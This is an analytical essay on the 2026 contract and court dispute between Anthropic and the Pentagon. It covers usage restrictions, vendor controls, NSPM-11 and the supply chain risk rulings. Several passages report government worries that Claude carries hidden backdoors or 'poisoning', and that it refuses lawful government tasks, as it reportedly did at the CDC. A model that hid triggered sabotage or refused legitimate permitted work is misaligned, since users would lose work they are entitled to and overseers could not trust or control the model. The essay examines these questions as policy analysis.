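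Biddle found no "System Oversight" section in the Google and xAI documents. That is only weak evidence that the two companies negotiated no oversight, because in September the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks. The files show that all four developers agreed in 2025 to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of future models. The government removed its descriptions of the products it later added to the deals, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

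### What "lawful" leaves open

A clause that permits every lawful use leaves open who decides whether a use is lawful. In practice the Pentagon decides first, usually with its own lawyers and often in secret. The vendor may never learn of the use. If it does and disagrees, its remedy comes months or years later.

Under standard federal procurement rules, a vendor in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards. The July 2025 awards fall outside those rules, so each vendor has only the remedies it negotiated. A vendor might be able to end its contract, but by then the use it objected to will already have happened.

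The law can also change, so OpenAI ties its limits to laws and policies "as they exist today". A later, looser rule would then not weaken the contract. This helps if Congress repeals a restriction or if the Pentagon rewrites its policy on autonomous weapons, which it can do without Congress. It helps much less if government lawyers reinterpret the existing text.

For years the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret interpretation of a law passed in 2001. In 2015, two years after the programme became public, a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had not authorised it. A vendor with an "any lawful use" contract would have had no grounds to object before the ruling, because the government's lawyers considered the programme lawful.

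### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is that elected officials and their appointees should decide how the military fights, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Fortune (2026) quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". There is also a practical concern. If each vendor kept its own list of forbidden uses, a command using four models would have to follow four sets of rules.

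Amodei accepted much of this in his statement of 26 February, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it was free to choose another contractor. Declining to sell a product for some purpose is different from deciding what the government does, because the government can buy elsewhere. This argument is good in a market with many sellers, but weaker when the seller is the only one on the classified networks, as Anthropic was, because a refusal then works like a veto until a replacement is ready.

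But the Pentagon had freely agreed to the restrictions. Elected officials were in charge and both prohibitions were in force when it made its award to Anthropic in July 2025. Those officials later changed their minds, which they were entitled to do.

Michael used his missile question to argue that a vendor's veto is dangerous. The danger in that scenario was small, because the prohibitions were only contract terms and Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a use on the Pentagon's networks. A commander who broke those terms in an emergency would have faced a legal dispute afterwards. The more realistic risks are that officers hesitate, that their lawyers advise against a useful tool, or that the vendor declines to supply the next model.

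The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic was worried about things that would never happen. Parnell wrote that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. He did not say such weapons were illegal, and a later administration may want them.

On surveillance, Amodei replied that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations from commercial sources without a warrant. No analyst could read all of these records, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's life, and do so for millions of people. Both men may have been right. Parnell may have used "surveillance" to mean intercepting Americans' communications, which generally requires a warrant, while Amodei used it to mean analysing data that the government already has or can buy.

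If the Pentagon really had no wish to use AI in the prohibited ways, the restrictions would have barely limited what it did. Its long fight against them suggests either that it wanted room for uses close to the prohibited ones or that it objected to a vendor setting limits at all. Hegseth's remarks about vetoes point to the second explanation, as do OpenAI's terms, since the Pentagon accepted similar-sounding limits once it kept the power to interpret them.

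Anthropic's argument that the law lags behind the technology is strongest on purchased data. Amodei noted that the intelligence agencies acknowledge that buying such data raises privacy concerns, and that members of both parties in Congress oppose the practice. But this is mainly a reason for Congress to act. A company that forbids a legal activity because it expects the law to catch up is relying on its own view of what the law should be. The prohibition would also have applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon could have done the same analysis with another model.

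The argument about reliability is harder for the government to dismiss, because a developer knows a good deal about how its own model fails. The Pentagon can reply that it tests each model before use and can judge the results itself. But the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that the department had sharply cut back its efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk to civilians, which makes that reply less convincing than it was.

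The reliability argument supports only a temporary ban on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI systems are not good enough for them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on improving the systems. A restriction that ended once a model passed an agreed test would have fit this argument better than a flat prohibition.

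Some people would want a human involved even if the models improved. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy's Safeguard* (2026) presents human involvement in the "kill chain", the decisions that lead up to a lethal strike, as a protection for democracy. On that view, an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake would still be dangerous, because it would carry out any order from its owner.

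### Contracts in place of laws

Tillipman thinks both sides were wrong to set rules on surveillance and killing by contract. Under the current arrangement, which Tillipman calls "regulation by contract," a few companies and one department settle these rules in private agreements that bind only the signatories, who can change them at any time. Altman announced OpenAI's surveillance amendment by posting an internal memo on X. No legislature debated the amendment, and no formal legal review had prompted it.

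A statute would apply to every vendor's model and to models the government built itself. It would stay in force if the government changed suppliers, and courts could interpret it in public. It would also address the government's complaint about unelected executives, because elected representatives would have written it. The Brennan Center says that Congress often can't see whether the military follows its own guardrails on AI, so a law would need some form of reporting to have much effect.

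But Congress had passed no such law by the time the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, and a vendor had to decide within days whether to sign. Contract terms were the only limits available. Tillipman's criticism also omits one benefit of these terms. The public learned about the question because a vendor refused to sign.

### When one vendor accepts

In the earlier fixed-price example, the buyer nets 65 with the incumbent's restriction and leaves for an unrestricted rival if switching costs less than 10. If the rival insists on the same restriction, which lowers the value of its model by the same 15, the buyer would get at most 60 from the rival and would stay with the incumbent even if switching were free.

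The effect of a vendor's refusal depends heavily on what its competitors do. If all four developers had held out for the same two prohibitions, the Pentagon would have gained nothing by replacing Anthropic, except to show that it could. Once OpenAI and xAI accepted "any lawful use", Anthropic's refusal gave the Pentagon a reason to switch. The companies could not easily have prevented this by agreeing on a common position, because an agreement between competitors on terms of sale can break antitrust law.

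Altman used the same reasoning with OpenAI staff. He said the company hoped to have models good enough for the government to put up with its safeguards, "even if our safety stack annoys them". But he expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". Each vendor can honestly say that holding out would achieve little because another will give way, and if they all believe this, they all give way.

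Anthropic's refusal also helped OpenAI get better terms. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and a boycott of OpenAI helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. OpenAI got its surveillance amendment within three days of signing. The Pentagon had just ordered the removal of the only model working on its classified networks, so it had a strong reason not to lose the replacement in the same week.

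Google's employees were less successful two months later. Hundreds urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge. Google joined the May agreements that same week. By then the Pentagon had other vendors willing to accept its terms, so it could have managed without Google far more easily than it had managed without Anthropic.

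## What a vendor can still control after delivery

Google's employees warned that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge, and every vendor on a classified network has the same problem. A use restriction is a promise by the customer, which the vendor can enforce only by detecting breaches or making them impossible.

In the earlier example, obeying the restriction left the buyer 15 worse off. Suppose a buyer caught breaking it would lose 50 through a lawsuit, bad publicity and trouble getting the next model. If the vendor has a 90% chance of discovering a breach, the buyer's expected loss from cheating is 45, so it obeys. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 5, and a buyer that cares only about its own gain will cheat. Real officials also follow contracts because their lawyers tell them to and because a colleague might talk to a reporter, so a restriction that the vendor can't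 police still has some effect.

### From contract terms to remote shut-off

Contract terms apply on any network, even without a technical connection to the vendor. The two prohibitions that Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms. The U.S. District Court called the company's usage policy for the Pentagon a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically. A vendor that learns of a breach can complain, sue or end the contract. But Anthropic's agreement on the policy was with its platform partners, so it might have had to pursue a company like Palantir, which it relied on to reach its users.

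Trained refusals don't depend on the vendor knowing how the customer uses the model. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it declines certain requests. Every copy then has those refusals, including one on a closed network. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

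This control is imprecise because a model has only the text it is given. That text usually doesn't show whether a list of phone numbers belongs to Americans or foreigners, or whether a person will check a target before anyone fires. A user can also split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. And training can block legitimate work, as it did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

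Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers, so a vendor can change them without retraining the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block a request or affect the answer. Anthropic can't read the scores, though the Pentagon could use them to look for misuse by its own staff.

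Usage logs would show a vendor what people ask its model to do. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it sent its one known question about a particular operation to a software vendor. Even a vendor with full logs might hesitate to act on them. At a July 2026 hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer, James Harlow, argued that no company executive should be questioning how and why the military uses the company's technology, according to Parloff's (2026) live account. An official who shares that view will distrust a vendor for asking questions.

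Cleared engineers on site can see more than logs would show. OpenAI's contract lets it place engineers with combatant commands, where they might notice, for example, that someone is building a surveillance tool. But they can't describe classified work to colleagues who lack clearance, and the government can revoke their own clearances. OpenAI's management has also discouraged employees from objecting to operations. According to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt, Altman told employees that they might approve of one military action and dislike another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." The engineers probably add to OpenAI's bargaining power mainly by helping command staff build work around its model, which makes the model more expensive to replace.

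A vendor can also withhold updates, which leaves the existing model running. It can shut the model off immediately from a remote location only if it has access to the computers that run the model.

### A delivered copy and a hosted service

How much a vendor can control after delivery depends mostly on who runs the model. Anthropic handed over a finished copy of Claude Gov, and after that it could not see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company told the appeals court the same thing in its "no kill switch" filing before the May hearing. The government gave the California court no evidence to the contrary.

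OpenAI has described a hosted service in which it runs the model in the cloud and keeps its own safety software working. A company that runs a model can normally change a filter, inspect the traffic or stop the service, unless the contract or the network's design prevents it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this OpenAI can do on classified systems, because the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of its contract.

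Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater" in an internal memo on the night the deal was announced. OpenAI had just taken his customer, but he had a point about the uses Anthropic cared most about, because a text filter, like a trained model, has trouble telling lawful analysis from mass surveillance.

OpenAI's arrangement, as the company describes it, gives the vendor more technical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. If the Pentagon had mainly feared that a vendor could interfere with a model, OpenAI's hosted service should have worried it more than Claude Gov did. The government's lawyers later said instead that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

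### What the Pentagon feared, and what it could prove

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the technical case in four pages on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He called the model a "black box" that could hide biases or backdoors (secret ways to control it).

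In a sworn declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was telling the California court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, argued at the July hearing that the government had changed its reasons only after the company showed that it had no control over deployed models.

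The claim about drift also failed. A deployed Claude model can't change on its own, and Anthropic can't feed it new data. It does become less useful over time because its training data doesn't cover later events, but a vendor can't time that decline to disrupt an operation.

The remaining concern was hidden behaviour. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said that Claude might contain "red line" restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Harlow developed the argument in July, saying that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specification but can't do the same with a frontier model. He said Anthropic could adopt a new policy and train it into the next version without telling the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin asked whether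 drones weren't much the same, since a manufacturer could hide a self-destruct function in any shipment. Harlow replied that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it can other products.

He was right that engineers can read a drone's software line by line, while nobody can yet read a frontier model's weights that way. But that limit applies to every developer's model, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's was no riskier than any other "black box".

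Swingle and Harlow were describing a refusal that the vendor had trained in without telling the Pentagon. The Pentagon's tests of each new version can reveal such a refusal because it is easy to see. Elsewhere the government warned of "poisoning", meaning deliberate sabotage that stays dormant until a trigger sets it off. Tests are less likely to catch this, since testers can try only the triggers they think of. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had done it or planned to. It told the court that it was auditing Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but never claimed that the audit had found any.

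Mongan argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and then quietly broken them. This is a good argument against the charge of poisoning but a weaker response to the worry about refusals, because a company can train its values into a model openly and sincerely and still deliver one that refuses a lawful order.

The two courts weighed this differently. Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals it encountered were malicious or even negligent, and noted that the Pentagon decided when to install any new version. The appeals court's majority emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority left the balancing of risks to the president and the defence secretary. Both courts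 described Anthropic's controls accurately, because the prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contractual, while Claude's general reluctance to do certain things came from its training and remained in the model wherever it was deployed.

If refusals were the real problem, the Pentagon could more simply have required vendors to disclose every restriction they train into a model, and rejected any version that refused too many of the department's test prompts.

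### The memorandum of June 2026

While the lawsuits were under way, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a rule for every vendor. It orders the defence department, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

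It is slightly unclear whether government approval would excuse disabling and degrading as well as modification. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies it to all three. On that reading, a vendor may keep a safeguard that blocks requests if the government has agreed to it.

Trump's rule covers what a company is able to do, even if it never does it. Taken literally, the rule is almost impossible to meet, because whoever runs the computers can turn them off. A cloud host such as Amazon could do more to stop a delivered copy of Claude than Anthropic could. Agencies will therefore have to rely on contract clauses for many systems, or run more models on their own machines. Trump also ordered a plan for new high-security government computing facilities, which would make it easier for agencies to run models themselves.

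The memorandum binds agencies and affects companies through their contracts. As far as the law allows, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, including subcontractors. They may do so "for default", which blames the vendor, or "for convenience", which assigns no blame. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes contract termination as the backstop for the ban on kill switches.

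The table applies the memorandum's wording to each control.

| Control | Delivered copy (Claude Gov) | Hosted service (as OpenAI describes it) | Under the June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Yes | Yes, within "any lawful use" | Not mentioned, but "prevent use" might cover them |
| Trained refusals | Yes, set before delivery | Yes | Survive if the government accepts the model |
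| Filters that block requests | No, only risk scores | Yes | Need the government's approval |
| Sight of usage | No | Not public | Not mentioned |
| Cleared engineers | Yes, but no view of prompts | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Remote shut-off | No | Possible in principle | Barred |
| Withholding the next version | Yes | Yes | Survives |

The memorandum would have changed little for Anthropic on the classified networks, since the company never had the powers the memorandum forbids. It could affect OpenAI's hosted service more. If OpenAI wanted to tighten a filter after discovering misuse, it would probably need permission from the customer it suspected. It might also need permission to retire an old model version, as AI companies often do with commercial services, because retiring a version disables it for anyone who still depends on it.

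The memorandum's effect on contract terms is less clear. A clause that forbids a use doesn't physically prevent it, so a vendor could argue that the memorandum doesn't apply to such clauses. An agency could answer that a commander who obeys the clause can't use the system, so the clause does "prevent use". The Pentagon hardly needs this argument, since Defence Secretary Hegseth had already told it to demand "any lawful use". The argument matters more for the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department, which his instruction didn't cover.

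The president also asked for "steerable" models, which he defined as those whose internal behaviour can be shaped towards given objectives. Testers could cite that definition to reject a model whose refusals persist. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which it must then review every year. The update could show whether the clause that freezes OpenAI's limits on weapons works in practice.

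### The next version

Nothing in the memorandum requires a company to build or deliver another model. A vendor that refuses to supply a new version hasn't disabled the old one, which keeps working as it did when it was installed. The licence determines how long the government may keep running it.

At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that it made little difference whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, because by then AI would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He was making a point for the government, which would have to trust Anthropic again with each release. But such rapid change also means that a customer that loses access to new releases soon falls behind.

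Withholding updates puts pressure on the buyer much more slowly than a shut-off would, as the earlier example shows. The incumbent's model is worth 100 to the buyer, a cleared rival's is worth 85, and switching costs 30. If the incumbent could shut its model off, the buyer would drop at once to 85 − 30 = 55, a loss of 45. Now suppose the incumbent can only withhold updates, and each release adds 5 to the value of both companies' newest models. The buyer's old model is still worth 100, so each release leaves the buyer another 5 worse off than it would be with updates. Its loss reaches 45 only after nine releases, when switching to the rival becomes as good as keeping the old model. At one release every three months, that takes more than two years.

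A buyer with that much time can prepare by making it easier to switch. If it cuts the switching cost to 5, the most it can lose is 20, a loss it reaches after four releases. Withholding updates therefore gives a vendor strong leverage only if it is far ahead or its customer can't easily switch. In practice, the vendor also loses the sale of every version it withholds.

Like the vendor, the Pentagon can stop a new model from reaching the network, because it must approve each new version. If the vendor trains a new version to refuse something and the Pentagon objects, the Pentagon can keep the old version and ask for changes.

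Trump tried to reduce the vendors' leverage. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. He also allowed agencies to use open-source models, customise commercial ones or build their own. An agency that could retrain a model itself would also escape some of the refusals the vendor trained into it, but would struggle to match a frontier developer's next release.

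An agency head may exempt a company from termination for up to a year where the relationship is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security", and must report the exemption to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The permitted reasons include operational need, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. A company with a model that has no substitute, like Mythos, could therefore break the policy repeatedly and keep its contract until a competitor caught up or the year ran out.

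## What a vendor risks by refusing

Any customer may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and for Anthropic that loss was small. Its July 2025 Pentagon award was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. But Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of two billion would be at least twenty times the award's annual value.

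It isn't clear when the award ended. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers later argued in California that the company still had its federal contracts. Judge Rita Lin replied that it had them because of her own order. The larger risk came from government powers that ordinary customers lack.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

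The Pentagon can exclude a company as a supply chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252 or 41 U.S.C. 4713. Defence Secretary Hegseth used both laws against Anthropic on 3 March 2026.

Congress passed the older law in 2010 because it feared that attackers could reach military networks through the worldwide trade in computer equipment. The law lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. It covers only the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions list the adversaries as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

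Before using the 2010 law, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which other measures he considered. An exclusion covers products that subcontractors supply for national security systems. It doesn't apply to other agencies or to a contractor's unrelated business.

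Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the head of any executive agency can use it. It defines risk more loosely than the 2010 law does. The threat can come from "any person" rather than "an adversary", and that person need only "manipulate" a product rather than "subvert" a system. A company normally gets notice and a chance to respond before it is excluded, but an agency head can postpone both by finding an urgent national security interest. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, called the 2018 law rarely used and noted that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

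Only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to an exclusion under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. That exclusion bars contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, but they may still use it in work for anyone else.

### The ban, the boycott and the Defense Production Act

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He cited no law. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the six-month phase-out, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to do so.

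Agencies with no military role acted within hours. The General Services Administration removed Claude from the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the housing finance regulator announced it was ending all use of Anthropic products. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub [subcontractor]".

A little over an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lin called this a secondary boycott, which pressures a company by threatening the firms that deal with it. Taken literally, the ban would have stopped an airline that sells tickets to the Pentagon from using Claude to answer passengers' questions. The ban also covered Amazon and Google, which host Claude and own shares in Anthropic.

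The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott. But in March they refused to agree to a court order against it and said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce such a boycott without legal authority, because it chooses its contractors and could quietly stop hiring those who ignored it.

On 24 February Hegseth had also warned Amodei that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders.

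He never did, so no court has decided whether the Act reaches that far. Commerce Department rules generally let a company refuse such an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the Commerce Department can override the exception, and that it wanted the same model with two clauses removed from the contract. Anthropic would not have had to retrain the model, because the two restrictions were only contract terms. A wilful violation of the Act carries a fine of up to $10,000, which is negligible for a company of this size, and up to a year in prison, which might worry its executives.

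| Measure | Legal basis | Reach | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | Ordinary procurement rules | Anthropic's own sales to the Pentagon | Lawful |
| Designation under the 2010 law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | National security systems, including subcontractors | Struck down on 27 August |
| Designation under the 2018 law | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld on 25 September, rehearing request pending |
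| Government-wide ban | President's order, which cited no law | Every federal agency | Ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Contractor boycott | None | All business between military suppliers and Anthropic | Struck down on 27 August |
| Compelled supply | Defense Production Act | Claude without restrictions | Threatened, never used |

### What Anthropic lost, and what it said it would lose

Anthropic's executives estimated that the company's revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50 to 100 per cent if all the measures stood. They made these estimates for a lawsuit, so they had reason to overstate the loss, but the government did not rebut them.

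More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of doing business with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration. Law firms sent clients alerts, and some suggested that contractors "may be best served by reevaluating their relationship with Anthropic". Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that Lin cited such advice to support her first ruling.

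Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members had seen "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some members had built Claude's work into products they sold to the government, and nobody had told them which rules now applied to those products. They also feared that officials could do the same to them without findings or a hearing. Industry groups also supported Anthropic in Washington, through TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). These groups have an interest in limiting what officials can do to contractors. But they weren't asking the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and some of the firms they represent would gain if it stopped.

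Amodei was much calmer in public, writing on 5 March that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected because the formal designation applied only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The D.C. Circuit quoted this when it weighed the company's losses. His account is compatible with the executives' estimate if he meant only the formal designation, because their estimate assumed that the boycott and the government-wide ban would stand too. Lin suspended the boycott after only 27 days, so nobody knows whether the larger estimate was right.

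A narrow ban can drive away customers it doesn't cover. After the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company whose engineers work on both military and civilian products may find it easier to ban Claude for everyone than to prove that it wasn't used on the military ones.

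### What it gained

Amodei told staff soon after the break that the public and the media "see us as the heroes" and that Claude was second in Apple's App Store. The D.C. Circuit also quoted the trade publication Digiday, which suggested that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might be "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years".

This popularity hurt Anthropic in court. To get an emergency order, it had to show it would suffer harm that no later ruling could repair. The judges cited the App Store ranking and the Digiday article as signs that it had partly profited from refusing.

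Employees of Anthropic's competitors also supported it. Besides the open letter by OpenAI and Google employees, staff of both companies filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people working in AI told Lin that the government's measures would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, so a reputation for keeping promises probably helps with hiring, but nobody has measured the effect here.

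The D.C. Circuit lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. The groups supporting Anthropic included former military leaders, 149 former judges and Catholic theologians. Courts don't decide cases by counting briefs, but the list shows that refusing the Pentagon did not isolate the company politically, and many of its allies had no commercial stake.

The government argued in California that Anthropic had hardly suffered, citing reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction had by then blocked most of the measures. The reports are more relevant to the designation under the 2018 law, which she had no power to suspend, because the company grew while that designation was in force.

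### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspends a measure until the court decides the case. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she found that the "broad punitive measures were likely unlawful". Her order suspended the president's ban, the boycott and the designation under the 2010 law. It left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other vendors by lawful means.

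The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. At the request of both sides, the appeals court for the western states then paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Lin's final judgment of 27 August rested mainly on the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing someone for speaking on a matter of public concern. The government's lawyers argued that the case concerned a contract, not speech. They added that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished for it.

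Lin answered that the usage restrictions were old too. Anthropic had kept them for two years, and in that time the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret clearance and praised its work. She found no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Under Secretary Emil Michael complained in a memorandum that it had acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

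The Pentagon's new demand and Anthropic's public refusal came too close together for the timing to show whether the government was retaliating. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, but it supports both sides. He gave Anthropic's contract terms as the first reason the risk had grown and its statements to the press as a later one. The boycott and the government-wide ban look more like retaliation, since neither was needed to get Claude off military networks.

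That difference in scope also mattered legally, because a government has more freedom to react to what its contractors say when it acts as a customer than when it acts as a ruler. Lin held that the government acts as a ruler when it tells private companies whom they may trade with. At the July hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

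Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a danger. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". She thought Anthropic could have used the notice to quickly correct the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company had remote access to Claude.

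Lin held that the 2010 law behind the designation is about covert sabotage and doesn't cover a company that openly insists on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with the company. He dated his memorandum 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. Hegseth sent Congress six identical notices without discussing any less intrusive measures.

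Judge Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacks the power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. She still ruled against the ban, because it was retaliation and came without notice. A president who gave the same order after proper notice, and without insulting the company, might have a better chance in court.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, had written the only brief for the government in Washington. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that officials can't end judicial review just by invoking national security. But he argued that she gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a crucial AI vendor keeps control over lawful military uses.

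That concern is real, because an officer planning an operation needs to know which tools will be available. It justifies removing Claude from military systems, which Lin allowed. It may also justify keeping contractors from building Claude into those systems. The government argued that ordinary procurement rules could not do this reliably, but Lin thought they could. The concern doesn't explain why a housing regulator had to give up Claude, or why a military supplier could not use it in its civilian business.

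### The Washington rulings

On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit, Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen Henderson, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not decide them. Instead, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", Anthropic, against the harm of forcing the military to keep dealing with an unwanted vendor in the middle of a war.

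The judges did accept that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and they sped up the case. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said in the Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* that the ruling and the Pentagon's actions created "substantial business uncertainty". After the ruling, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

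At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government reported. Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

The same judges upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. Under the 2018 law, a risk exists if someone may manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and the majority thought this was enough. It did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

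Anthropic had pointed out that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority replied that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic shapes through training. The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of reviewing every possible use of Claude by every prime contractor.

The majority held that any failure to give notice had done no harm. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its reasons on 19 March, the company replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

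Henderson, also a Republican appointee, dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deception. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

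The majority's best argument is that Congress had the 2010 law as a model when it wrote the 2018 one and replaced "adversary" and "subvert" with broader terms. But the majority's reading is hard to limit. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. By those definitions, a company that sells mapping software with a user limit is manipulating its product to deny a function.

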